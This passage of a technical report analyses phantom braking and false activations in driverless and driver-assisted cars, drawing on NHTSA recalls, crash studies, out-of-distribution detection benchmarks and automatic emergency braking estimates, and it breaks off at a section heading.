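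Accounts differ on how much the car slowed. The driver said it slowed to a stop, while the police report, as summarised in Jalopnik's *Tesla In Full-Self Driving Mode Caused 8 Car Pile-Up On Bay Bridge* (2022), said it slowed from about 55 mph to about 20. The Detroit Bureau reported that the video shows no outside reason to brake, but a video of the road can't show what the software detected or whether it was in control. A month after the crash, AP (2022) reported that NHTSA was sending a team to investigate and that the car "may have been using" the software. A driver who has just caused a pile-up has a reason to blame the car, so the driver's statement to police is weak evidence on its own.

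The lane change made the braking more dangerous, whoever commanded it. Suppose two cars in the left lane are travelling at 55 mph, two seconds (49 metres) apart. A car 5 metres long that moves into the middle of this gap leaves only 22 metres to the car behind. If it then slows by 35 mph and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap formula shows that the gap shrinks by 23.5 metres, so the driver behind hits the car despite having kept a safe distance before the lane change.

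NHTSA's large Tesla investigation, which found no collisions, covered only the Model 3 and Model Y. If the Bay Bridge driver's account is correct, the software made a much larger error there than in the typical slowdown NHTSA investigated.

### Braking for someone behind the car

In December 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after three reports of crashes in which a Cruise car braked hard in response to another road user approaching quickly from behind, and the two collided. Each car had a safety driver behind the wheel, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024). Having a safety driver therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will override the system in time.

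NHTSA analysed 7,632 times that Cruise's software had commanded hard braking. It selected them by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking" (NHTSA, 2024), so the total would include hard stops for pedestrians who had stepped into the road. The agency concluded that Cruise cars had contributed to ten crashes. Four of these injured a vulnerable road user, a term that covers pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

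Ten crashes in 7,632 events is about one in 760. If only a tenth of the events were needless and all ten crashes came from those, the risk per needless event would be one in 76. The published figures don't show which rate is closer to the truth.

Cruise recalled the software in all 1,194 of its cars in August 2024 and gave three reasons for the unexpected braking. The system could wrongly predict the path of a cyclist or motorcyclist following closely, its sensors could become less precise when that person was very near, or it could react wrongly to a supposed risk ahead that was unrelated to the follower. Only the third resembles the usual idea of phantom braking, since in the first the software misjudges the path of a real person.

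Braking is a poor response to a vehicle that is about to hit the car from behind. A plausible explanation is that the software expected the rider to overtake and cut in. Slowing down would then make room for the rider, but it shortens the gap if the rider stays behind. Suppose a cyclist travelling at 10 metres per second is 5 metres behind a car travelling at 8. If the car keeps its speed, the cyclist has 2.5 seconds to steer past. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the gap closes in one second, and the closing speed at impact rises from 2 to 8 metres per second.

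Cruise told NHTSA that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. NHTSA still asked the company to file a recall, and closed its inquiry into the braking in August 2024 after Cruise presented data showing that software updates had reduced hard braking. A system can brake needlessly less often than people do and still have a fault that its maker can fix.

The same inquiry covered Cruise cars that were immobilised on the road. None of the incidents NHTSA reviewed led to a crash or an injury. The agency thought the risk depended heavily on where the car stopped and whether other drivers could see it, and the automatic hazard lights helped make it visible. Approaching drivers have more time to respond to a car that has been stationary for a while with its lights flashing than to one that has just braked in front of them.

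Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a similar problem. NHTSA opened an inquiry in May 2024 after two motorcyclists were injured when they ran into the backs of Zoox vehicles that had braked suddenly. NHTSA (2025) concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries.

Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles in March 2025. Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) describes two situations that led to the recall. In the first, the software could react too cautiously and brake harder than necessary when a traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near the adjacent crosswalk. In the second, a motorcyclist was rapidly approaching from behind, and Zoox said the software might have "incorrectly anticipated a collision". Zoox had already updated all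 the vehicles by November 2024, and NHTSA closed its inquiry at the end of March 2025.

Drivers behind a car at a green light expect it to go, so a hard stop surprises them more than it would at a red light. Slowing for a cyclist who might ride into the road is reasonable, and in the Zoox case the software had detected a real cyclist. The error was partly that the car braked too hard. Gentler braking would have allowed for both the cyclist and the traffic behind.

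### Misjudged cars, barriers and swerves

Some recalls of driverless cars concern the opposite error, in which the car responds too late. In spring 2025 Zoox recalled another 270 vehicles after a robotaxi hit a passenger car. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the robotaxi braked hard but could not avoid the other car. According to Zoox, the problem arose at more than 40 mph when a vehicle edged into the road from a perpendicular driveway. A driver edging forward may be about to pull out or about to wait, and the software must either predict which or slow down in both cases. If it slowed down for every car in a driveway, many of the slowdowns would be unneeded.

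Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because its software had led to collisions with road barriers, according to the campaign document *Robotaxi Open Letter*. Barriers don't move, so errors in predicting their paths can't have caused these collisions, though prediction errors did cause the problem behind the recall over school buses.

Steering around a false obstacle could be more dangerous than braking for it. A car that accelerates sideways at 3 metres per second squared covers one metre in 0.8 seconds, so a driver one metre to the side has less than the 1.5 seconds drivers usually take to react. Brake lights don't warn of a swerve either. However, an automated driving system has sensors on all sides and can check whether the next lane is free, so a swerve should cause a collision only if the system also misjudges the vehicle alongside.

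Zoox recalled 332 vehicles in December 2025 because a software error could make them cross the centre line, according to *Zoox, Inc. Recalls Reported in 2025*, a list drawn from NHTSA's data. The entry doesn't specify whether the vehicles were steering around something. An oncoming driver couldn't tell whether a vehicle had crossed the line to avoid a nonexistent object or because of poor lane-keeping.

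Sideswipe rates are a rough check on how often swerves end in a collision. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that driverless Waymos had 77 percent fewer sideswipes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. That would be hard to explain if the cars often swerved into neighbouring vehicles. The figure doesn't show how often the cars swerve, however, because a swerve into an empty lane leaves no crash report.

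Workplace injury reports include some events that crash reports leave out. Waymo and Zoox test drivers suffered whiplash and sprains from hard braking and sudden manoeuvres in 2024 and 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in three cities in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after unexplained braking.

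Zoox says it fixed the defect behind its braking recall, but SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* suggests that hard braking has continued in testing. The records cover only employees, so they give no rate for passengers. They also do not show how much of the braking was unnecessary, since a hard stop that saves a pedestrian can also injure the neck of someone in the car.

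### Missy Cummings's study

The strongest claim that driverless cars often brake for nothing comes from Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former NHTSA safety adviser. In *Identifying Research Gaps through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis*, she and Ben Bauchwitz analysed crashes of Cruise, Waymo and Zoox cars in California. Much of the data came from reports that companies must file under a 2021 NHTSA order. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) gives the main results, which cover more than 200 crashes from December 2021 to November 2023.

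Cummings first compared crash rates. On roads other than interstates, human drivers had 224 non-fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and drivers for services such as Uber and Lyft had nearly 1,400. Waymo had about 1,000, Cruise up to 3,000 and Zoox up to 4,000. According to Land Line, these differences are not statistically significant because the driverless cars had covered so few miles. Cummings therefore turned to the causes of the crashes.

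In nearly half of the driverless cars' crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind, about twice the share among human drivers' crashes. About half involved the car detecting an object that did not exist, while only 10 percent resulted from a failure to detect a real one. Nearly a third followed unexpected actions by other road users. Cummings concluded that phantom braking had contributed to many of the rear-end crashes and that the companies were too quick to blame the drivers behind for not paying attention.

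If the figure for nonexistent objects is right, false detections are a far bigger problem for these cars than missed ones. But people outside the company can't easily confirm that an object did not exist. Teoh and colleagues read the same kind of crash report and found that nearly all the narratives had redactions, some of them complete. A narrative may record that the car slowed but not why, and the reason could be a shadow, a pedestrian on the pavement or a car two vehicles ahead. Land Line doesn't explain how the study distinguished between these. The two figures are also nearly the same, at about half, so the study may have inferred some of the false detections from the rear-end crashes themselves.

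### Crash rates and shares of crashes

In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an article in IEEE Spectrum, Cummings wrote that self-driving cars have rear-end collisions at roughly twice the rate of cars driven by people. A doubled rate per mile would show that other vehicles hit self-driving cars more often, which a doubled share of crashes would not show.

Teoh and colleagues' results show how much the two can differ. Their study compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. The table's rear-end figures cover two-vehicle crashes, and the shares are calculated from the study's counts.

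| | Driverless Waymos | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Hit another vehicle from behind, per million miles | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Hit from behind by another vehicle, per million miles | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Hit from behind, as a share of all crashes | 20% | 11% |

Crashes in which the vehicle was hit from behind make up nearly twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' crashes, much as Cummings found. But per mile, other vehicles hit Waymos from behind 40 percent less often than they hit human-driven cars. The share is high because Waymos had so few crashes of other kinds, and in particular rarely ran into the vehicle ahead.

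The 40 percent reduction is uncertain because it comes from only 13 crashes. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 65 percent below the human rate to 3 percent above it, so Waymo's data are compatible with no difference but not with twice the human rate. Cruise and Zoox don't publish the mileage needed for such a comparison.

The researchers classified any crash involving a cyclist or motorcyclist as a cyclist or motorcyclist crash, even when the rider had hit the back of the car. The 13 crashes therefore leave out the type of collision that led to the Cruise and Zoox inquiries. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists and one with a motorcyclist, too few to tell whether its rate for either is better or worse than the human rate.

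Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver and divided crashes into 11 groups. They found no statistically significant disadvantage for Waymo in any group. This doesn't prove that Waymo is at least as good in every group, because a real disadvantage can go undetected in a group with few crashes. Waymo also has an interest in the outcome, though IIHS independently reached a similar overall conclusion.

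Other researchers have used insurance claims, including Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), whose study Teoh and colleagues cite as consistent with their own results. Claims data avoid differences in crash-reporting rules, but liability claims depend on fault. If a driverless car stops needlessly and the driver behind hits it, the claim will normally be against the driver behind. A count of liability claims against the driverless car could therefore miss most of the harm that needless braking causes.

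### What a crash from behind shows about the braking

Legal fault and cause can differ in the same way in any rear-end crash. The law usually expects drivers to leave enough room to stop, so the driver behind is at fault. But if the car ahead had not braked needlessly, there would have been no crash. Operators who blame the other drivers may be right about the law without answering Cummings's objection.

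Reporting rules inflate the crash count for self-driving cars compared with human drivers. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, and one report describes a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. About half of human drivers' crashes are never reported to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the narrative of each self-driving car crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78 percent of the 736 crashes, or 80 percent of the rear-end crashes among them.

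This probably explains much of the difference between the IIHS results and Cummings's crash rates. The researchers judged 18 percent of Waymo's reported crashes serious enough for a police report. Eighteen percent of Cummings's rate of about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles is about 180, below her figure of 224 for human drivers. The calculation is rough, because the two studies cover different periods and the 18 percent depends on subjective judgements.

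Where and how the cars drive also matters. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. A robotaxi on city streets stops often for lights, pedestrians and passengers, and each stop risks a rear-end collision. Uber and Lyft drivers do more similar work than the average driver does, and by Cummings's figures they crash more often than Waymos do.

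The self-driving car is very often stationary in these crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes one group of eight crashes, from the company's early testing, in which another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. In six, the Waymo had stopped at a traffic signal or sign, and in two it was slowing gradually.

*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of more recent crashes in the newsletter Understanding AI, found the same pattern. Waymo reported 78 serious crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

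| What the Waymo was doing | Crashes from behind |
|---|---|
| Stopped at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
| Stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger | 4 |
| Waiting in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

The 13 crashes into a moving Waymo, about a quarter of the total, are the most likely to involve needless braking, though some of those Waymos were probably driving normally. The crashes in which a Waymo was yielding are harder to classify, because braking for a pedestrian is justified even if the driver behind did not expect it. Safe Autonomy, a blog about self-driving safety, lists a similar crash, in which a vehicle hit a Cruise car that had stopped for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the passengers suffered minor injuries. The driver behind may have expected the car to roll through in front of the pedestrian, as a human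 driver might have.

Teoh and colleagues also judged which vehicle was the likely main contributor to each crash. Among the 53 rear-end crashes serious enough for a possible police report, the self-driving car was the striking vehicle in about 6 percent and the main contributor in 13 percent. If it was the main contributor whenever it was the striking vehicle, it was also the main contributor in about four of the roughly 50 crashes in which another vehicle hit it. That share is far below Cummings's estimate that half of all crashes involved nonexistent objects. It may be too low, because the companies wrote the narratives and had little reason to volunteer that their cars had braked for nothing.

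A car that is rarely hit from behind may still brake needlessly. As a hypothetical example, suppose a robotaxi makes two necessary stops per mile, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of being hit from behind. Over a million miles, those stops would lead to 0.2 crashes on average. If the car also brakes hard for nothing once every 1,000 miles, with a one-in-10,000 chance of being hit each time, that adds 0.1 crashes. The total of 0.3 is below the human rate of 0.43 in the IIHS study, even though needless braking causes a third of the crashes. To find the real proportion, investigators would need the recorded sensor data for each hard stop, including the many that ended without a crash.

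Cummings is most concerned about driverless trucks at motorway speed, where she expects sudden braking to make a truck jackknife. The damage in her California cases was small because the cars were moving slowly, and the driverless Waymos in the IIHS study did not use motorways. Their record on city streets is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a false stop at 65 mph.

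## Can a system tell that an input is unfamiliar?

Many needless stops and misread signs would do less harm if a car could detect that a scene was unlike its training data, a task researchers call out-of-distribution detection. The car could then give its own output less weight, slow down early or check another source. The best methods do very well on some road tests and fail on others, partly because a scene can be unfamiliar in several ways that need different remedies.

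### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

| What is unfamiliar | Example | What can help | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conditions | A stop sign at night or under snow | Training pictures taken in those conditions | Objects that fit none of the classes |
| The object | A ladder lying on the road | A test for things that match no class | Familiar objects in odd places |
| The place | A stop sign pictured on a billboard, or a traffic cone in the middle of a lane | Maps, and models that learn where things belong | Familiar objects in their usual place that look different |
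| An alteration | Stickers chosen to make a classifier misread a sign | Other sensors, and training on altered signs | Alterations designed to beat those defences |

Unfamiliar conditions are the covariate shift described earlier, and unfamiliar objects are the semantic shift. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* tests the two shifts separately and then together. To test changed conditions, for example, it uses street pictures with artificial fog.

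Training a network to tolerate changes in appearance helps it read signs in fog, but may also lead it to classify a ladder as part of the road surface. A detector sensitive to odd textures should pick up the ladder, but it may also flag the fog. It may well miss a traffic cone in the lane, because the cone looks like any other cone. Altered signs are even harder to detect, because someone who knows how the detector works can look for an alteration that causes both the classifier and the detector to fail.

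Several failures described earlier did not depend on unfamiliar inputs, including the lost radar setting in the Paccar trucks, conventional radar's inability to measure height, and the communication fault in Tesla's test release. Comparing the scene with the training data does not address these problems, but calibration checks, better sensors and testing of new software do.

### Five ways to score an input

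Most detection methods reduce the input to a single number and flag it if the number crosses a threshold. The simplest one uses the softmax probabilities that the classifier has already computed:

unfamiliarity = 1 − highest class probability

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that also reflects how high the class scores are, which softmax ignores:

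energy = −log(sum of e^(score) over all classes)

Training tends to lower the energy of the training pictures, so high energy is a sign that a picture may be unfamiliar. In one example, a network trained on pictures of animals and vehicles assigned 100 percent confidence to its answer for a familiar picture and 99 percent to its answer for a picture of a house number. The energies were further apart, at −11.19 for the familiar picture and −7.11 for the house number.

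To see the difference, suppose the hypothetical three-class sign classifier from earlier flags a picture if the highest probability is below 90 percent or the energy is above −2.

| Picture | Scores for stop, yield and speed limit 45 | Probability of "stop" | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 4, 1, 0.5 | 93% | −4.1 |
| Red panel A | −1, −5, −5 | 96% | 1.0 |
| Red panel B | 5, 1, 1 | 96% | −5.0 |

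Panel A passes the probability test more easily than the real sign does, but it fails the energy test because all three of its scores are low. Panel B passes both tests.

A third method looks at the features, the numbers from which the last layer computes its scores. It measures how far they are from the average for each class and takes the nearest class:

distance² = (f − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − m)

Here f is the list of features for the new picture, m is the class average, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. If they vary independently, the formula finds how many standard deviations each feature is from its average, then squares and adds the results. Suppose stop signs average 8 on a "redness" feature, with a standard deviation of 2, and 6 on a "corners" feature, with a standard deviation of 1. Panel B measures 11 and 2, so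 it is 1.5 standard deviations from average in redness and 4 in corners. The distance is the square root of 1.5² + 4², or about 4.3, so a threshold of 3 would flag the panel as unfamiliar.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied this distance at several layers of a network to detect both unfamiliar and deliberately altered pictures.

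A fourth approach is to train several networks and compare their answers. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced such groups of networks as a way to estimate uncertainty. One simple measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of their answers:

disagreement = √(average of (each network's probability − mean probability)²)

If five networks give "stop" probabilities of 96, 90, 60, 35 and 19 percent, the mean is 60 percent and the standard deviation, which measures their disagreement, is 30 percentage points. The first network alone would have seemed certain. Running five networks takes five times the computing, and networks trained on the same pictures may all make the same mistake.

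The last method uses a network that redraws the image. It has learned to redraw ordinary roads, so it should do worse on a ladder:

reconstruction error = average of (pixel value − redrawn pixel value)²

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) notes that such methods tend to need a lot of computing power, which makes them less suitable for a moving car.

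### The case against these scores

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that adjusting the scores will not make them reliable. A classifier learns only the features that separate its training classes. If redness is enough to separate stop signs from the other signs in the training set, the network does not need to learn about corners. Panel B is then only 1.5 standard deviations from the average stop sign, so the system does not flag it as unfamiliar.

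In one experiment, researchers used feature distance to detect pictures of dogs with a network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.537, because the network's features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats. With larger networks, using only the most informative features raised the score by more than 0.1 on average. But finding those features required examples of the unfamiliar pictures, and a selection that helped with one collection made detection worse on others.

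Uncertainty scores have a different weakness. They measure how uncertain the choice between labels is, so they don't reliably show whether any of the labels fits. A classifier may score two labels almost equally for a stop sign half hidden by a branch, even if such signs are familiar, and it may label an unfamiliar object with high confidence, as it did with panel A.

Li and colleagues extend the criticism to groups of networks, bigger models and outlier exposure, which shows the network examples of unknown objects during training. Their argument about outlier exposure is the easiest to test on road scenes. Developers usually paste unrelated objects into street pictures and train the network to treat them as unknown. If the network learns only to spot pasted objects, the method should fail on unknown objects that were actually in the scene.

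### Results on road scenes

Road benchmarks usually ask a program to mark every pixel that belongs to an unfamiliar object. Researchers set the threshold so that the program finds 95 percent of those pixels, then count the share of ordinary pixels it also marks. This is the false-positive rate at 95 percent detection. (Liu and colleagues use the same name for the reverse: the share of unfamiliar pictures that pass when 95 percent of familiar ones do.)

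Two benchmarks are the most widely used in this field, and both treat an object as familiar if it belongs to one of the 19 classes in Cityscapes, a collection of European street images. One of them, Fishyscapes, has two parts. The first consists of Cityscapes images with artificial objects inserted, and the second shows real objects left on roads in Germany. The images in the second part come from an older collection, LostAndFound, which counted children and bicycles as anomalies even though networks trained on Cityscapes are trained to recognize both. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, Fishyscapes filtered those images out.

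For the other benchmark, *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), Chan, Lis and colleagues used only real pictures and withheld the correct answers so that developers could not tune their methods to them. One track has 100 pictures with 26 types of unfamiliar object anywhere in the scene. The other has 327 pictures of obstacles on the road, from stuffed toys to tree stumps, and counts anything on the road surface as an obstacle, whether or not the network was trained to recognize it. The obstacle track is closer to what a car needs. Another 85 pictures show night scenes and extreme weather such as snowstorms, but Chan and colleagues left them out of their experiments because these pictures differed too much from the rest.

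The table gives the lowest false-positive rates in three comparisons. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) reports the Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan results and includes its own method in the comparison. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues) reports the Indian results, and *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) reports the lidar result. One winning method comes from *OoDDINO* (2025). UNO, PixOOD and LIDO are other research methods.

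| Test | Method | False-positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes, inserted objects | Mu and colleagues | 0.04% |
| Fishyscapes, real objects | PixOOD | 0.54% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles on the road | *OoDDINO* | 0.05% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, whole scene | UNO | 1.98% |
| Indian streets, after training on Indian streets | UNO | 3.0% |
| Indian streets, after training on Cityscapes | PixOOD | 73.7% |
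| Lidar, new roads in all weathers | LIDO | 32.66% |

Small differences between methods mean little, because results depend on the test version. For the same older method on the real Fishyscapes objects, Mu and colleagues report a rate of 14.5 percent and *OoDDINO* reports 33.5 percent. But the improvement since the simple scores is too large for the test version to explain. On the inserted objects, *OoDDINO* lists 23.3 percent for the highest softmax probability, 11.7 percent for the feature distance, and 0.85 percent for a 2023 method that used outlier exposure.

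The Indian test shows how fragile this progress is. UNO wrongly marked 3.0 percent of ordinary pixels as unfamiliar when trained on Indian streets, but 92.9 percent when trained on Cityscapes. At a less demanding threshold, where it wrongly marks 5 percent of ordinary pixels, the Cityscapes-trained version still finds 79 percent of the unfamiliar ones. The remaining fifth are so hard to detect that trying to find them makes it mark almost everything.

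Switching to a new camera hurt performance as much as moving to a new country. Even for the version of UNO trained in India, the figure rose from 3.0 to 89.7 percent on clips from a consumer dashcam. Poor light also hurt performance. The figure for RbA, another method trained in India, rose from 3.4 percent by day to 74.4 percent in pictures taken at night, at dawn or in rain and fog.

These figures bear on the dispute over whether outlier exposure addresses the problem. It cut RbA's rate on Indian streets from 73.4 to 3.9 percent. After training on Cityscapes, however, RbA's rate with outlier exposure was 80.7 percent. Li and colleagues seem to be right that the network does not learn what "unfamiliar" means in general. Outlier exposure can still be very useful on roads like those in the training set, seen through the same camera.

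Restricting the search to the road surface also helps some methods. With this restriction, PixOOD's rate was 4.3 percent after Indian training and 5.1 percent after Cityscapes training, probably because tarmac looks much the same everywhere. UNO's rate still rose from 1.2 to 90.8 percent. Of two reconstruction methods in the same test, one marked 8.4 percent of ordinary road pixels and the other marked all of them.

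Lidar can measure a ladder's shape whatever its colour, but methods for spotting unfamiliar objects still raised many false alarms on lidar data. Yan and colleagues drove a car with a lidar and six cameras past boxes, ladders, shopping carts and other objects in sun, rain, snow and darkness. The best method wrongly marked a third of ordinary points as unfamiliar, and many methods marked nearly all of them. With one of the lidar networks, energy marked 82.6 percent of ordinary points, against 47.3 percent for softmax, which it had beaten on ordinary pictures. Adding cameras gave no consistent improvement. When Yan and colleagues fixed the threshold in advance, as a carmaker would have to, about 99 percent of the points the best method marked belonged to ordinary things.

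*CODA* (2022) tests whether ordinary object detectors find unusual objects at all. Its dataset contains 1,500 real scenes with about four such objects each, in more than 30 categories. Standard detectors' average recall, a measure of how many objects they found, was at most 12.8 percent. That result is four years old, so it is weak evidence about current detectors.

### Familiar objects in the wrong place

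Mu and colleagues designed their method for objects like a cone in the lane. They took background objects from Cityscapes pictures, pasted them onto the road in the same kind of picture, and had people remove the implausible results. The objects keep their familiar textures and lighting, so the network has to learn that they don't belong there. Adding these 6,000 pictures to the training data raised average precision from 92.1 to 94.1 percent on a test set of 60 pictures. Average precision measures how well the network finds unfamiliar pixels without marking ordinary ones.

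The gain is modest, and the method has drawbacks. It wrongly marked a horse-drawn carriage and some distant mountains, whose appearance and position were both new to it. On the real Fishyscapes objects, its false-positive rate was 11.6 percent, much higher than PixOOD's. Mu and colleagues attribute this to the small, isolated obstacles in that set. Objects pasted onto the road also don't test the billboard problem, because a stop sign pictured beside the road is roughly where a stop sign should be, and the useful clue is the advertisement around it.

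### From a false-positive rate to alarms per hour

A rate of 0.05 percent may not be negligible, because it is measured per pixel and a car reacts to objects. Converting the pixel rate to an object rate requires assumptions about how large a typical false object is and how long it lasts.

false alarms per hour = (frames per hour × road pixels per frame × false-positive rate) / (pixels per false object × frames per false object)

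In the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, ordinary road covers about 39 percent of the image, or 810,000 pixels of a 1,920 by 1,080 image. At a false positive rate of 0.05 percent, the program wrongly marks an average of about 405 of those pixels per frame. If each false object covers 60 by 60 pixels and lasts one second, and the camera takes 30 frames a second, there are about 400 false alarms per hour, or one every nine seconds. If the false objects cover ten times the area and last three seconds, there are about 14 per hour.

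At the 3 percent rate for Indian streets, the same calculation gives 24,000 alarms an hour, with six or seven in view at any moment. Reducing that to one an hour would require a false-positive rate of about 0.0001 percent.

These figures don't predict how a real car would perform. A designer would choose a stricter threshold, since a car can detect an obstacle without identifying 95 percent of its pixels, and tracking would remove the briefest errors. But every picture in the benchmark contains an obstacle. Obstacles are rare on ordinary roads, so most alarms there would be false even if the false-alarm rate were low, as with emergency braking.

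### What the car should do after a flag

A flag means that the software's label is unreliable, but the car still has to determine whether there is anything to avoid. A plastic bag and a rock may both fail to match any class, and stopping for the bag is a false activation. If Waymo's fleet averaged 15 mph over its two million miles a week, one needless stop per hour of driving would add up to more than 130,000 a week.

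Ignoring the flagged object is no better, since it may be the rock. It is more reasonable to give the doubtful sensor less weight, as with the glare-blinded camera in the earlier fusion example. If the software leaves out a flagged camera image altogether, the radar detection in that example makes an obstacle 8.7 percent likely. At that probability, and with the invented costs used earlier, the car would brake gently rather than hard and wait for a better view.

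The right response also depends on what is unfamiliar:

- Fog or darkness affects the whole image, so there is no particular object to brake for. The car can lower its speed and keep a longer gap, and a driverless car may have to find a safe place to stop if the conditions persist.
- For an unknown object in the lane, its height and width matter more than its name. Lidar, stereo cameras or newer radar can supply them, and the car may be able to steer round it.
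- For a doubtful sign, the car can check its map.

The system can hand the decision to a person, but this works poorly at short notice. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 33 metres at 80 km/h before doing anything. A remote assistant also needs time to react and can give wrong advice, as happened with the Waymo in the Austin school bus case.

### Models that combine images and language

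Some developers hope to avoid the fixed list of classes by building on large vision-language models, which learn from huge numbers of pictures paired with text. That training data may include descriptions of toppled cranes and horse-drawn carts even if no driving dataset contains them. A vision-language-action model also turns camera images and written instructions into a planned path or steering and braking commands. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls these models "particularly promising" for rare and ambiguous situations because of their broad knowledge and step-by-step reasoning.

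That is a reason to expect better driving in rare scenes, but most of the measured support comes from narrower tasks. For example, *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) used features like those of CLIP, the image-and-text model that did best on rare traffic signs, to mark unfamiliar objects. It improved on an established method by 6.4 points on the whole-scene track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. Recognising unfamiliar objects more often is useful, but it doesn't show that a car will respond to them correctly. To show that, testers would have to run the same car through the same rare scenes with and without the language model, and count needless stops as well as missed hazards.

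Knowledge from language can also remove a warning that the car needed. Yan and Elger look for gaps in the area that a network recognises as road, then use CLIP to compare each gap with descriptions of the 19 familiar classes. If CLIP matches the gap to a class with more than 80 percent confidence, the system treats the object as ordinary. This removes false alarms for cars and pedestrians, but it could also dismiss a traffic sign that the wind has blown into the lane, because traffic signs are one of the familiar classes.

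The models also introduce new errors. Because they take instructions in words and can read text in the camera image, they may treat the words on a sign or poster as an instruction. They can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer, which makes the error harder for a supervisor to notice. Large models can also be slow. Mu and colleagues list 0.28 seconds per image for a method that passes its detections to a large general-purpose image model and 0.07 seconds for their own, although on different hardware. A car at 80 km/h travels about 6 metres in 0.28 seconds.

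## Tests and rules for false activations

Rules for automatic emergency braking (AEB) have to weigh the crashes it prevents against the crashes its false activations cause. Researchers have measured the benefit far better than the harm.

### What AEB prevents

IIHS estimated that AEB halves front-to-rear crashes by comparing crash rates for the same car models with and without the system. NHTSA also cites an IIHS estimate that AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 percent.

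The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool data with NHTSA, found a similar result for front-to-rear crashes in a much larger sample. Its 2025 study combined equipment records for about 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. AEB prevented 46 percent of these crashes in models from 2015 to 2017 and 52 percent in models from 2021 to 2023. Pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by only 9 percent, but that figure includes cyclists, whom many older systems could not detect.

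A 2021 IIHS study of heavy trucks covered 62 trucking companies and more than two billion miles. Per mile, trucks with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 41 percent less often than trucks without it and had 12 percent fewer crashes of all kinds. The second figure is closer to AEB's net effect because it also includes crashes in which another vehicle hit the truck from behind. Trucks with only a collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead 44 percent less often and had 22 percent fewer crashes of all kinds. False braking is one possible reason for the gap between the two systems, but the fleets that bought each one may also have had different routes and drivers.

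The estimates for cars count only crashes in which the equipped vehicle hits something. A net figure would also need the crashes that false activations cause:

crashes caused = miles driven × false activations per mile × share of false activations that cause a crash

The complaint files described earlier don't include either of the last two numbers, because drivers don't report most harmless events. Without them, we can't calculate the net effect for cars, but we can estimate a break-even point. If every light vehicle in the US had AEB and it prevented half of the nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes recorded in 2019, it would prevent about 1.1 million crashes a year. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so one false activation per 100,000 miles would mean 30 million a year. One in 27 of those would have to cause a crash to cancel the benefit. At one false activation per 2,000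 miles, about one in 1,400 would have to cause a crash.

The benefit is therefore very likely larger than the harm, unless false activations are both common and dangerous. But this comparison treats all crashes as equal, and a false stop on a motorway may injure more people than the average crash AEB prevents.

### What the US standard requires

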